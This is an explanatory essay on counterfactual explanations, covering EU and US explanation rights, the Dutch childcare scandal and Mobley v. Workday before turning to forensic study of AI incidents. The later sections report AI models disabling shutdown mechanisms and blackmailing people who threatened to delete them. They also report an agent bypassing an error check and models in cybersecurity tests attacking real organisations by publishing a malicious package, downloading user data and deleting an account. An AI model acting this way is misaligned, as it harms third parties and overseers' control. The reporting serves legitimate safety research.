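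Changing only the protected trait solves this for the invented bank, which records birthplace. Suppose the bank stops recording it and instead gives points for ten years of credit history in the country. Editing her birthplace would then change nothing, because the software never sees it, yet someone who arrived four years ago cannot have ten years of local history. To ask what would have happened if she had been born here, we have to decide whether she keeps her short record or gets the longer one she would probably have had. The fairness test that Matt Kusner and colleagues proposed in 2017 uses the longer record, but it needs a model of cause and effect, which Wachter and colleagues wanted to avoid.

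### What companies have to explain

European law has mostly dealt with the first question. An Austrian phone company refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her a poor risk. Yet the information the agency gave her, including a score, showed her credit as very good. The Court of Justice of the EU, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), ruled that data protection law entitles people in her position to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. Neither a formula nor a description of every step is enough, because neither is concise and easy to understand.

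The Court added that the Austrian judges could find it sufficient to tell her how far different data about her would have led to a different result. That is very close to a counterfactual explanation, though the Court did not require it or say that it would always be enough. It would not have told her why the agency's information made her look creditworthy when its assessment did not. The Court said that she also has a right to an explanation of that difference, if the Austrian court finds that the two results really differed.

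Comparing one customer with others requires the others' data. An expert appointed by the Austrian court thought the agency should produce a list of scores from the six months before and after the woman's own, calculated by the same rule, so that she could check the information it gave her. The Court of Justice did not give her a right to see such a list. A company that believes the information contains other people's data or trade secrets must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs how much she may see. An applicant who suspects that a bank treated a similar person better may therefore have to rely on an official to compare the files.

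That right concerns decisions that software makes by itself. The EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation when somebody makes a decision based on a high-risk system's output. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* says the affected person can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. The article does not mention comparison with similar cases, and it applies only where other EU law does not already provide the right.

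Article 86 has little practical effect yet. Under the general date in the amended timetable, reproduced in Holistic AI's *Article 113*, it has applied since August 2, 2026. But the rules that define which systems are high-risk do not apply until December 2, 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, examples from Paul Weiss' *Next stop on the digital omnibus*. The European Commission's *AI Omnibus Q&A session* (2025), a presentation on the proposed delay, acknowledged that Article 86 would have no practical effect until those rules applied, because no system would count as high-risk.

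Some people may have to wait longer. The change was made by the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), whose preamble describes a grace period for types of system already on the market before the deadline. These systems can stay in use without additional obligations as long as their design does not change significantly. A bank that keeps its old scoring software may therefore not have to give its customers an explanation under Article 86.

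In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires a lender that refuses credit to give the applicant an *adverse-action notice* that states the specific principal reasons or says she can ask for them. The notice doesn't have to say what would have changed the result, and the official commentary lets a lender write "length of residence" without adding that it was too short. But the reasons must be the ones the lender actually used. For scoring systems, the commentary suggests naming the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average for people who only just passed, or for all applicants.

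This method would have exposed the invented bank's first rule. Suppose the people who barely passed earned £42,000 on average, owed £7,000 and had lived at their address for three and a half years, and that one in five was born abroad. Compared with them, the refused applicant scores 4 points less for birthplace, 2 less for income and 1 less for time at her address, but 1 more for debt. An accurate notice would list her birthplace first, and an American bank could hardly send it, because the same Act forbids discrimination by national origin. The method works less well for the bank's second rule, because "length of credit history" looks harmless on a notice.

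### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax office pays parents part of the cost of childcare in advance and can reclaim the money later. For years, parents who could not prove they had paid their full share could lose a whole year's benefit. Many owed tens of thousands of euros, and officials treated many as fraudsters. A parliamentary committee concluded in December 2020, in a report called *Unprecedented Injustice*, that the state had violated basic principles of the rule of law. The government resigned a month later.

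The tax office also had software that scored applications for risk, so that officials could check the riskiest. In July 2020 the Dutch data protection authority found that one of the software's indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, which it judged unlawful and discriminatory. In December 2021 it fined the tax office €2.75 million for this and other misuse of nationality data.

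An individual explanation could miss the discrimination. Suppose, using invented figures, that 1,000 Dutch parents and 1,000 foreign parents receive the benefit, and 100 in each group have lost a receipt. The office checks 10% of the Dutch parents and 30% of the foreign ones. It will catch about 10 Dutch parents and 30 foreign ones, and it can truthfully tell all 40 that they would have kept the money if they had kept the receipt.

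That explains what each parent should have done differently, but not why the office caught a foreign mother and not a Dutch father who had also lost a receipt. She would struggle to find him, because nobody asked for his receipts and so no file records that one was missing. But anyone with the selection figures can see that the office checked foreign parents three times as often. The lower limit on the probability of necessity then implies that at least two thirds of the foreign parents who were caught would have escaped a check if the office had treated them like the Dutch ones, though the figures cannot identify which parents those were.

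The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights compared groups in this way in 2022 and found that the tax office had selected parents of foreign origin for checks more often than others. Many of these parents were probably Dutch citizens. The institute presumed discrimination on this basis, so when a parent complained, the office had to prove that it had not discriminated against her. The group comparison therefore helped parents who could never have found a similar parent who had been treated differently.

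Wachter and colleagues also expected large-scale statistics to reveal systematic bias better than explanations of individual decisions. But an organisation can't compare ethnic groups unless it knows who belongs to them, and the Dutch case shows how it may misuse that information. The 2026 amendment to the AI Act is meant to address both problems. It allows more organisations to process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, to detect and correct bias, but only where strictly necessary and where other data would not work. They must delete the data afterwards.

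### Mobley v. Workday

Rejected job applicants in the United States have no general right to the kind of statement of reasons that lenders must provide. WSB-TV's *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings* (2026) reports that Derek Mobley sued Workday in 2023, claiming that its algorithm discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled. Many employers use Workday's software to handle applications. Hale's *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening* (2026) reports his allegation that the software blocked him from more than 100 jobs before employers could consider him. Workday denies that its software discriminates.

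Mobley says in his complaint that one rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. The timing suggests that software made the decision, but it doesn't explain why the software rejected him rather than somebody else. The number of rejections doesn't explain that either, because an applicant of any age could receive 100 rejections if employers wanted qualifications the applicant didn't have.

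In 2024 the court dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination but let him continue under *disparate impact*, a theory under which a practice can be unlawful if it disadvantages a protected group without a good enough justification, whatever anybody intended. In May 2025 the court provisionally allowed other applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim. The main comparison is therefore between the rates at which the software lets older and younger applicants through.

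Such a comparison must account for the jobs people apply for. Suppose the software passes 5% of applicants for senior posts and 20% for junior ones, regardless of age. If four in five older applicants want senior posts and four in five younger ones want junior posts, 8% of the older group will get through and 17% of the younger. The gap looks like age discrimination, although the software treated old and young alike within each type of job. Differences between jobs can also hide real discrimination, so the parties will need figures for similar jobs as well as overall totals.

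*Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026) reported in June that a federal judge had refused to dismiss claims against Workday. The claims include disability discrimination and violations of California employment law, according to *Workday to face lawsuit over hiring bias in AI-driven HR software* (Sunil, 2026). Workday, which is based in California, had argued that the state's civil rights laws did not apply. The judge replied that this would expose the company to the laws of all 50 states and of countries around the world, according to Law360's *Workday Position In AI Bias Suit May Boomerang, Judge Says*. The ruling does not decide whether the software discriminated.

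An expert could test the software by resubmitting the same applications with the signs of age removed. Deleting a date of birth or a graduation year is easy, but a CV that lists 25 years of work still reveals the applicant's rough age. If the expert deletes the early jobs as well, the software may score the applicant differently because the CV now shows less experience.

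## Why the model went ahead instead of stopping

When an AI agent does harm, investigators usually want to know why it went ahead rather than stopping or asking somebody. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, an essay on how to investigate such cases, calls a bad action a *mistake* if the AI system caused harm without realising it, and *misalignment* if the system knew it was going against what the user wanted and did it anyway.

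The invented shop's agent made a mistake if it simply trusted the settings file that listed the live database as a test copy. If it instead opened the database, found that morning's orders, concluded that the engineer would want to keep them, and deleted them anyway to finish the job, that would be misalignment. The command and the damage would be the same in both cases.

Confusion and an attempt to escape oversight call for different repairs. In the essay's example, an agent deletes the code that monitors it. If the agent was confused and only trying to make the program run faster, a simple filter that holds destructive commands until a person approves them should be enough. If it was trying to escape oversight, it will look for a way around the filter, and the developer will need stronger and more expensive protection.

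The definitions also suggest testing an agent by giving it the information it may have lacked. A mistaken agent should then stop, whereas a misaligned agent would be expected to carry on because it already had the information. Results are rarely this clear, partly because the definitions don't cover every case. An agent may know that it is harming someone but believe that the user has permission to cause that harm, or it may suspect that it is doing harm and never check.

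### Alarming behaviour with innocent causes

The essay lists ten alarming cases for which researchers later found a more innocent cause. In one, models working through mathematics problems disabled the mechanism about to shut them down, even when their instructions forbade it. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda traced this apparent self-preservation to confusion about whether to finish the problems or obey the shutdown instruction. The behaviour disappeared once the prompt made clear that the shutdown instruction took priority.

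In another case, testers planted fake defamatory material about Anthropic in the web results that Claude Opus 4.5 received, and the model made up different results. Anthropic concluded that the model had taken the planted text for an attempt to hijack it, which it had been trained to ignore, although its behavior looked like a cover-up.

The label "innocent" fits some of the ten cases better than others. Hopman and colleagues studied models that blackmailed people who were threatening to delete them. Claude Opus 4.1 did so in 86% of runs when the prompt told it to consider what its situation meant for its ability to keep pursuing its goals, and in 18% without that instruction. The instruction explains the higher rate, but not why the model sometimes resorted to blackmail without it.

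The shutdown result shows that the unclear instructions made a difference, and it counts against a drive strong enough to override a clear instruction. It does not rule out a weaker preference for carrying on that affects the model only when its instructions conflict, because that preference would have produced the same result.

### Reading first, then testing

Researchers call this kind of investigation *model forensics*. *Model Incrimination* sets out a two-step protocol for it. Investigators first read the model's chain of thought, which is not always faithful but is a rich source of hypotheses. They then test those hypotheses, mainly by editing the prompt or the simulated surroundings and checking whether the behaviour changes as each hypothesis predicts. Nobody can look up the true reason for a model's action, so the paper's standard of evidence is agreement between independent experiments.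 The paper applies the protocol to six simulated tasks in which agents behave badly.

In one task, the model Kimi K2 Thinking had to add an automatic error check to a software library and then save a small file to the project. The library already contained many errors, so the new check blocked the save. Kimi could either fix all the errors or violate its instructions by getting around the check. It got around the check in 13% of runs, and its reasoning often included remarks about how much work it would take to fix the errors.

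Kimi took fewer shortcuts when there were fewer errors to fix, as expected if it was avoiding effort. When the researchers described the situation in the third person, it never recommended leaving the errors alone. If it had misunderstood the job, it should sometimes have done so. The shortcut was therefore intentional.

It is harder to establish whether Kimi knew that the developer would disapprove. The researchers let it choose how much of its work a reviewer would see. An agent with something to hide should choose the narrow review more often after a shortcut than after honest work, but Kimi did not. This is only weak evidence in its favour, because Kimi may have noticed that it was in a test or found the choice confusing, and a model can cut corners without being willing to cover it up.

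Changing one thing at a time can also miss causes, as with the two arsonists. Aditya and Gerson asked the model Kimi K2.5 to improve a company's funding pitch. The company's documents included a legal review showing that its main client used the product to surveil an ethnic minority in Myanmar. The model blew the whistle in 65% of runs. Removing the ethical content reduced the rate to 35%, and only removing several concerns together brought it close to zero. Moving the story to Sweden appeared to have no effect until the researchers had removed some of the stronger causes.

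The essay treats a motive as a simple factor that helps to explain a model's behaviour across many situations, so it can discuss motives without deciding whether a model wants anything. It also concedes that a model may represent a belief at one point in a text and not at another, in which case "did it realise?" may have no single answer.

### What Anthropic concluded in July, and why it changed its mind

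In July 2026, Anthropic searched the records of about 141,000 cybersecurity test runs and found three incidents in which its models had broken into real organisations' systems. All the tests were *capture-the-flag* exercises, in which a model has to break into a simulated machine and find a hidden piece of data. The prompts stated that there was no internet access, but the models did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that provided the test environment. The prompts also set no limits on where the models could look.

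| Model | What it did | How it described the target |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious package on PyPI, a public registry of Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used one security company's leaked credentials to enter its database. | Simulated |
| An internal research model | Lost contact with its assigned target, searched nearby addresses and broke into a stranger's system | Simulated, until it recognised a real company and stopped |
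| Claude Opus 4.7 | In four runs, attacked a real company with almost the same name as its fictional target. It downloaded users' data and, in one run, deleted an account. | Real, but part of the exercise |

On July 30, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described the incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure" than a failure of alignment. (The harness is the software that runs a test.) The models reached the internet through an open path rather than by breaking out. They had been told they were offline, so they believed, "arguably reasonably", that what they found was simulated. The newest of the three models stopped once it realised that its target was real.

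"Operational failure" and "alignment failure" are answers to different questions. The misconfiguration explains why the models reached real systems rather than being blocked. It doesn't explain why they attacked those systems rather than stopping, because a model that stopped would have had the same internet connection.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published on September 9, 2026, keeps the earlier explanation of the misconfiguration but changes the explanation of the models' behaviour. It attributes that behaviour to two forms of misalignment, *biased reasoning* (interpreting evidence in ways that justify carrying on) and *recklessness* (pursuing a task even when this could cause harm). The company regretted having made strong claims about Claude's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed". For the new assessment, it also questioned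 the models, examined their internal activity and replayed parts of the incidents. The replays are the most useful of these for explaining why the models went ahead.

### How a replay works

A *replay experiment* restarts a model partway through a transcript to find out what would have changed its behaviour. Anthropic's version went roughly like this:

1. Choose a point in the transcript, usually just before the action that needs explaining.
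2. Give the model everything it had received and written up to that point, and let it continue many times. The share of continuations that contain the action is the baseline.
3. Edit one thing, such as a tool's output, a message from the user or the opening of the model's next piece of reasoning, and let the model continue many times again.
4. To follow it for several turns, have another model invent the results of its commands, since nobody wants to attack the real target again. (A turn is one round of reasoning and action.)
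5. Have an AI grader check each continuation for the action, and compare the rates.

The edit is an intervention in the sense used in structural causal models. If it changes the rate by more than chance would, the edited item makes a difference to what that model does at that point in the transcript.

### Mythos 5 and the signs of a real target

Mythos 5 reached the real internet at about its 30th action and chose its plan about 40 actions later. Soon afterwards it wrote that publishing the package on the real PyPI would be a real attack and "NOT okay", but it then concluded that the internet was probably simulated.

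Anthropic tested whether clearer evidence that the target was real would have stopped the model. It restarted the model at action 67, just before the model committed to the plan, and added signs of a real system, such as genuine certificate details. The model then wrote that its target might be real in about 88% of continuations, up from about 11%, but it still acted outside the test environment in about 45%, the same as before. An earlier restart, at action 58, gave a similar result. The model acted outside the test environment in 74% to 89% of continuations, whether the added signs pointed to a real system or a fake one.

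If Mythos 5 had gone ahead only because it lacked evidence, the extra evidence should have held it back, but it took a more explicit edit to do that. When Anthropic added a line stating that the host was live on the public internet and was not a replica, the model never used the original route to upload the package. In 22% of those continuations, however, it looked for a simulated place to upload it instead. The statement was therefore fully effective if the foil is leaving the real registry alone, but less effective if the foil is giving up the plan.

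The result counts against the view that the model was indifferent to harming real people, but it doesn't fit a simple mistake either. Anthropic's word "recklessness" fits well, because in criminal law it means knowingly taking a serious risk of harm without justification.

When Anthropic showed other copies of Mythos 5 each tool output from the incident by itself, they judged 79% of the outputs likely to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly made that judgement in only 1% of its actions. Some of this gap may be reasonable, because the copies did not see the earlier context, which included the statement that there was no internet access. Anyone who trusts that statement has a reason to treat realistic details as part of a simulation.

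Anthropic also suspected that the model continued partly because it had already started. To test this, Anthropic inserted a message reminding the model that only the systems named in its task were in scope.

| Turns between the reminder and the action | Replays in which the model stopped |
|---|---|
| None | 90% |
| One | 55% |
| Two | 45% |
| Three | 40% |
| No reminder given | 0% |

In July, Anthropic thought that clear limits in the prompt would probably have kept the models off the internet. The reminder's fading effect makes this less certain, because Mythos 5 took more than 1,800 actions and an opening instruction would soon have been many actions back. But a rule at the start might have prevented the model from forming its plan, and a replay from action 67 cannot test that.

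### The internal model's lucky stop

In July, the best evidence that newer models behave better was that the internal research model had stopped without prompting. Anthropic later restarted the model repeatedly from the point where it recognised a real company, letting it take up to ten actions each time. It backed off in only 5.5% of these replays, so the encouraging result in the July report was probably a rare outcome.

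The model might still have stopped later. If it had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every further ten actions, it would have taken about 120 actions to reach an even chance of stopping. If the same tendency governed all of its decisions, it might never have stopped. Anthropic does not know which is closer to the truth.

The company's name did matter. When Anthropic replaced it with an invented one, the model never backed off. The real name helps explain why the model backed off when it did, even though it did not make backing off likely, just as Smith's syphilis helps explain his paresis even though most people with syphilis never develop it.

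Edits to the model's own reasoning had much larger effects. The model stopped every time when its next piece of reasoning began by stating that the situation was real, and never when it began by stating that the internet was simulated. With a neutral opening, it stopped 14% of the time, more than double the rate with no edit. That difference may be chance, or interrupting the model's reasoning may affect what it does, whatever words are inserted. It is therefore safer to compare an edit with a neutral edit than with no edit.

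Anthropic changed the instructions so that the model could end a broken task without penalty if it gave a valid reason. In replays that started when its assigned target went down, the model always quit within four turns, but when they started later, as it was debating whether the internet was real, it quit within ten turns only 40% of the time. One explanation for why the model looked for other machines instead of stopping is therefore that nobody had offered it an acceptable way to stop.

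A fourth incident, which Anthropic found in August, suggests the same thing. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable and tried to abandon the exercise, but a misconfiguration prevented the exit command from working. During the run, the model tried to give up seven more times and also broke into a third party's machine. A working exit might well have prevented the break-in, but Anthropic has not replayed this incident to find out.

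### Opus 4.7 and the missing permission

Claude Opus 4.7 wrote in its reasoning that it had found a real website with real users, but it assumed the site was part of the exercise because the site shared the fictional company's name and the test machine could reach it. Evidence that the site was real should therefore have little effect on the model's behaviour, while evidence that the model lacked permission should have a large effect. The replays confirmed both predictions.

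| What Anthropic added | Only read pages or user data | Scanned, changed data or tried to bypass a login | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 47.9% | 20.8% | 69% |
| A registration record showing a business several years old | 50.0% | 16.7% | 67% |
| A notice from the site that access was not permitted | 20.8% | 2.1% | 23% |
| A message from the operator prohibiting access | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The decision to go ahead was a careless mistake about permission, because the question of who owned the site or had authorised the attack came up in only 1.5% of replays.

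We can use these rates to estimate the chance that an access notice would have prevented what the model did (the "probability of necessity" for the missing notice). For any engagement with the real company, that chance is at least (69 − 23) / 69, or about two thirds. For the more intrusive actions, it is at least (20.8 − 2.1) / 20.8, or about 90%. In both cases it could be as high as 100%. For the 90% figure, a notice counts as having worked even if the model still read users' data, as long as it did nothing worse.

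These limits depend on rates that may be off by chance. Anthropic does not give the number of runs, but every percentage in the table fits 48 runs per condition, which Anthropic could easily confirm. If so, the 2.1% is a single run, and two more like it would have reduced the lower limit for intrusive actions from 90% to 70%. Allowing for chance in both rates, a rough 95% range for the lower limit is 42% to 81% for any engagement and 25% to 99% for intrusive actions, so the figure for any engagement is more reliable, though less striking. Multiples of 48 would also fit and would narrow both ranges. Because both ranges extend below 50%, a court that needed better than even odds should ask for more runs, which cost little compared with a lawsuit.

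Both limits also use a foil that suits Anthropic, because the website that lacked the notice belonged to the attacked company, which had no reason to expect a stranger's test. The fairer foil for the people who ran the test is the operator's message, which ended all engagement in the replays. But the model read that message close to the point of attack. Anthropic found that reminders became less effective in this incident too, so the same prohibition might have worked less well if given at the start, some 1,800 actions earlier.

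### What the replays leave open

All these replays begin with the model's earlier behaviour already in its context. When Mythos 5 restarts at action 67, it has already left the test environment and spent dozens of actions exploring the internet. The replay can help explain why it continued, but not why it left the environment and began exploring. Anthropic also built full simulations that start from the beginning, but their problem is that the model would be right if it decided it was in a simulation.

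The edited scenes may also be unrealistic. A model would not normally find a line in a tool's output declaring that a host is real, so it may take the line as an instruction to stop rather than as evidence that the host is real. If so, the drop to 0% shows that Mythos 5 obeys hints from its operator, which is less reassuring than if it stopped out of concern for real people.

Errors by AI graders matter less for comparisons than for absolute rates. If a grader misses the same share of harmful actions with and without the notice, the lower limit on the probability of necessity doesn't change, because it depends only on the ratio between the two rates. The limit would change if the notice influenced the grader, for example by making the grader stricter about what counts as an attack.

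Even perfect replays would be consistent with several explanations. Mythos 5 may have wanted to finish its task and reasoned towards conclusions that let it continue. It may have learned in training, which took place mostly in simulated environments, to assume a simulation whenever it was unsure. Or it may have recognised the danger without writing this down. In any of these cases, a model could write "this may be real" more often and act no differently.

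A separate incident provides stronger evidence that the model can identify the harm. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Mythos 5 with internet access deliberately enabled. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs. In the worst run, according to AISI (2026), the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the test in simulation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that attacking would harm real people.

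A simple mistake can't easily explain that. Being asked may have led the model to consider something it would otherwise have overlooked, so its answer doesn't prove that it had the harm in mind when it attacked. But a model that recognises the harm when asked, and attacks when nobody asks, is dangerous whether or not it had the harm in mind. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Anthropic would have had less to retract in September if it had followed that recommendation in July.

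Anthropic has released the Mythos 5 transcript, but outsiders have not yet fully checked Anthropic's analysis of the July incidents. By September 9, Anthropic had signed an agreement with METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, for an investigation with wide access to transcripts and staff. The agreement runs for an initial eight weeks and can be extended. As of early December, METR does not appear to have published its findings. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was also written for METR, but it is based solely on Anthropic's August report.

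### Replaying with the same luck

An ordinary replay draws new random numbers for each continuation, so it measures how often the model stops. An investigator might prefer to rerun the incident itself with the same random numbers, adding only the notice. *Gumbel-max* methods come close to this. Michael Oberst and David Sontag proposed them for counterfactual questions in 2019, and other researchers have since applied them to language models.

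Under the Gumbel-max method, the software takes the logarithm of the probability of each possible next fragment of text, adds a separate random number drawn from a lopsided bell curve called the Gumbel distribution, and picks the fragment with the highest total. Over many draws, it picks each fragment in proportion to its probability. All the randomness is in these numbers, which don't depend on the prompt, so an investigator can keep them, edit the prompt, and see what text the same numbers would have produced. If nobody saved the numbers, she can generate sets of numbers that would have produced the original text and use those.

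This doesn't by itself settle what would have happened in that very run, because the answer depends on how the software turns random numbers into choices. In the shop example, we can treat the agent's decision as a single choice, with the same rates as before. With the engineer's sentence, the agent deletes the live database in 30% of runs, deletes the test copy in 60% and asks first in 10%. Without the sentence, the figures are 5%, 10% and 85%. Suppose the agent deleted the live database, and we remove the sentence but keep the same random numbers.

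| How the software chooses | Still deletes the live database | Deletes the test copy | Asks first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gumbel-max | 17% | 0% | 83% |
| One random number from 0 to 1, with the options laid end to end in the order live, test, ask | 17% | 33% | 50% |
| The same, in the order ask, live, test | 0% | 0% | 100% |

In the bottom row, for example, a random number between 0.10 and 0.40 leads to the live deletion when the sentence is present. Without the sentence, those same numbers always lead the agent to ask, because every number up to 0.85 does.

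All three methods produce exactly the same rates in ordinary runs, with or without the sentence, so investigators could not tell from any number of ordinary replays which row is right. Yet the chance that this agent would have asked first is 83%, 50% or 100%, depending on the method. Investigators might learn from a complete log which method the software used. That would settle what this machine would have done, but the order in which a programmer happened to list the options is a poor basis for blaming or excusing anybody.

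One advantage of Gumbel-max is that it switches from the original outcome to an alternative only if the edit has made that alternative more likely relative to the original. Removing the sentence cuts both kinds of deletion to a sixth of their former rates, so the method never turns one kind into the other. This rule is sensible, but it is an assumption about luck, just as it is an assumption that a warning never causes harm.

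The problem is worse in long transcripts. Once the edited run produces a different word, the remaining saved random numbers apply to different text, and soon the agent is sending commands whose results somebody has to invent. By then, there is little meaning in keeping the random numbers fixed. Tian and Pearl's limits, which hold however the software makes its choices, put the chance that the shop's live database would have survived without the sentence at between 83% and 100%. That range includes the values in every row of the table.

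## Why this version of the model failed and another did not

A replay keeps the model fixed and changes its input. After an update, people usually want to compare the old and new versions on the same input. The engineer's request and the shop's files are the same as last month, so why did the new version delete the data when the old one checked the contents first and stopped?

The classic way to answer such questions is the *method of difference*, which John Stuart Mill described in *A System of Logic* (1843). It compares a case in which something happened with a case in which it didn't. If the cases differ in only one circumstance, and it is present only where the thing happened, that circumstance is the cause, an indispensable part of the cause, or the effect. The order of events usually rules out the last of these. In Mill's example, we know that a gunshot through the heart killed a man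 because he was in full health a moment before and only the wound had changed.

Software companies have several ways to approximate this. A version history lists what the company changed and when, so an investigator can see which change came just before the first complaints. This timing is only weak evidence that the change caused the failure, because users and their tasks change too. In a staged release, the company gives the new version to a random share of users while the rest keep the old one, so investigators can compare the two versions over the same period. A rollback restores the old version for everyone. If the failure then stops, coincidence is an unlikely explanation.

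All of these work best when a release changes one thing, and releases rarely do. Suppose the shop's update brought both a new model and a new system prompt, with these rates of deletion:

| | Old prompt | New prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 5% | 6% |
| New model | 6% | 40% |

A developer who tests each change by adding it to the old system will see one extra deletion per 100 runs from each and approve both. After the accident, undoing either change would lower the deletion rate to 6%, so both made a difference. Rolling back the whole release would show only that something in it mattered. Testing every combination of two changes requires four versions of the system, and ten changes would require 1,024.

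### Three post-mortems from 2025

OpenAI had this problem in April 2025, when an update caused GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, to flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. The foil is the previous version's more balanced behaviour. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that the company tests many adjustments separately and then combines them. This update combined a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings with changes to memory and fresher data. OpenAI's "early assessment" was that each change had looked beneficial by itself, but that together they may have weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery.

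OpenAI evaluated the combined model and tried it on a small group of users. This was a reasonable comparison, but it measured whether people liked the answers, and user feedback can favour agreeable ones. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy.

The rollback is good evidence that something in the update was responsible. The evidence is imperfect because OpenAI had edited the system prompt the night before, which had already relieved much of the problem. It is still unknown which change, or combination of changes, was responsible. The ratings are an obvious candidate, but to confirm this OpenAI would have had to train the same update without them, and its post reports no such test.

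xAI had an easier job in July 2025, after Grok praised Hitler in replies on X. Here the foil is Grok's behaviour before an update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7. According to the company's statement, quoted at length in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), the update accidentally brought back a set of old instructions. Instructions are only text, so xAI could run *ablations*, which remove part of a system to see what changes, without retraining anything. It traced the behaviour to three passages. They told Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct, to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and keep things engaging.

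The statement gives no rates, so outsiders can't tell whether each passage mattered alone or only with the others. Grok's later behaviour doesn't settle the question either, because xAI removed the old code and also "refactored the entire system".

Elon Musk instead blamed the underlying model. Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler* (2025) reproduces his complaint that he had spent hours on the system prompt but that "too much garbage" was coming in at that level. xAI's statement, however, described the faulty update as independent of the underlying model. Both could be right. If the model was the same on July 7 and July 8, it can't explain why Grok changed overnight, but it might still explain why those instructions led Grok to praise Hitler when they would have made another company's chatbot merely rude. Somebody could test this by giving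 both chatbots the same prompt.

Musk had also called Grok "too compliant to user prompts". The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *xAI apologizes for Grok's extremist antisemitic posts* reports that the historian Angus Johnston called the company's explanations "easily falsified" and rejected the idea that users had simply manipulated Grok. Engadget notes that some of the posts were unprompted. This is strong evidence against blaming users, but weaker evidence against blaming the three passages, since an instruction to be engaging and unafraid of giving offence can do harm even without a hateful user.

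The contrast can also be between users of the same model. In August and September 2025, some users got noticeably worse answers from Claude while others, using the same model in the same week, did not. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) traced the difference to three faults in the systems that run the models.

| The fault | Whom it affected |
|---|---|
| Some requests went to servers set up for much longer texts | Users of Sonnet 4, mostly those who got it directly from Anthropic |
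| Misconfigured servers sometimes favoured very unlikely words, such as Thai ones in an English answer | Users of Opus 4, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4, but not through other companies' platforms |
| A compiler error sometimes discarded the most probable next word | Users of Haiku 3.5, and probably some users of Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 |

The routing fault affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in its worst hour, but never more than 0.18% of those made through Amazon's service. It tended to affect the same people repeatedly, because once a request went to the wrong server, follow-up messages usually went there too. One person could therefore have problems all afternoon while a colleague had none, depending on which server received their first messages.

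The compiler error shows how the answer can depend on the date in the foil. Anthropic had been suppressing the error with a workaround since December 2024, without understanding the full problem, and removed the workaround in late August. The removal explains why Haiku 3.5 went wrong in August rather than in July, but the workaround was only needed because of the compiler error.

Anthropic tested its diagnoses mainly by fixing or rolling back each fault. The faults overlapped, which made this difficult and produced what the company called "a confusing mix of reports that didn't point to any single cause", as quoted in InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). The compiler error appeared or disappeared depending on unrelated details, including whether engineers had switched on debugging tools. Anthropic never reproduced it on Sonnet 4 and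 rolled that model back as a precaution. Nobody can say how many of Sonnet 4's bad answers the error caused, and any one of them may have been an ordinary mistake.

### Goblins, and a better class of evidence

By spring 2026, companies were making finer comparisons. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* is about complaints that its coding agent had become worse. The same models still worked normally for customers who used them directly, which suggested that the problem was in the product built around the models. Anthropic eventually traced the complaints to three separate changes to that product.

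One change was a line in the system prompt that limited the length of answers. Anthropic shipped it on April 16 alongside a new model, Opus 4.7, so a user who noticed a decline that day could have blamed either. Anthropic removed lines of the prompt and tested both the new model and the old one. On one evaluation, both did 3% worse with the length limit. A fault in the new model would not have lowered the old model's score.

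A second change was harder to find. Since March 26, a bug had been discarding the agent's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for over an hour. Two unrelated experiments hid the bug from Anthropic's engineers at first, partly because the software the engineers were testing differed from what customers had. A comparison can fail when the case assumed to be normal also has something wrong with it.

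OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) provides a strong example. Starting with GPT-5.1, OpenAI's models used goblins and gremlins in their metaphors more and more often, and OpenAI traced the habit to a single reward.

The version history showed that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% after GPT-5.1 launched. A comparison between users then narrowed the search to ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality, which produced only 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions, nearly 80 times as many per response as the rest of ChatGPT. OpenAI next compared outputs that the model had written for the same task during training. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style gave higher scores to outputs that mentioned goblins or gremlins.

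That explained the habit in the Nerdy personality but not elsewhere. OpenAI therefore tracked the mentions through training and found that they rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy prompt. The habit had apparently spread, perhaps partly because OpenAI reused the model's outputs as training examples.

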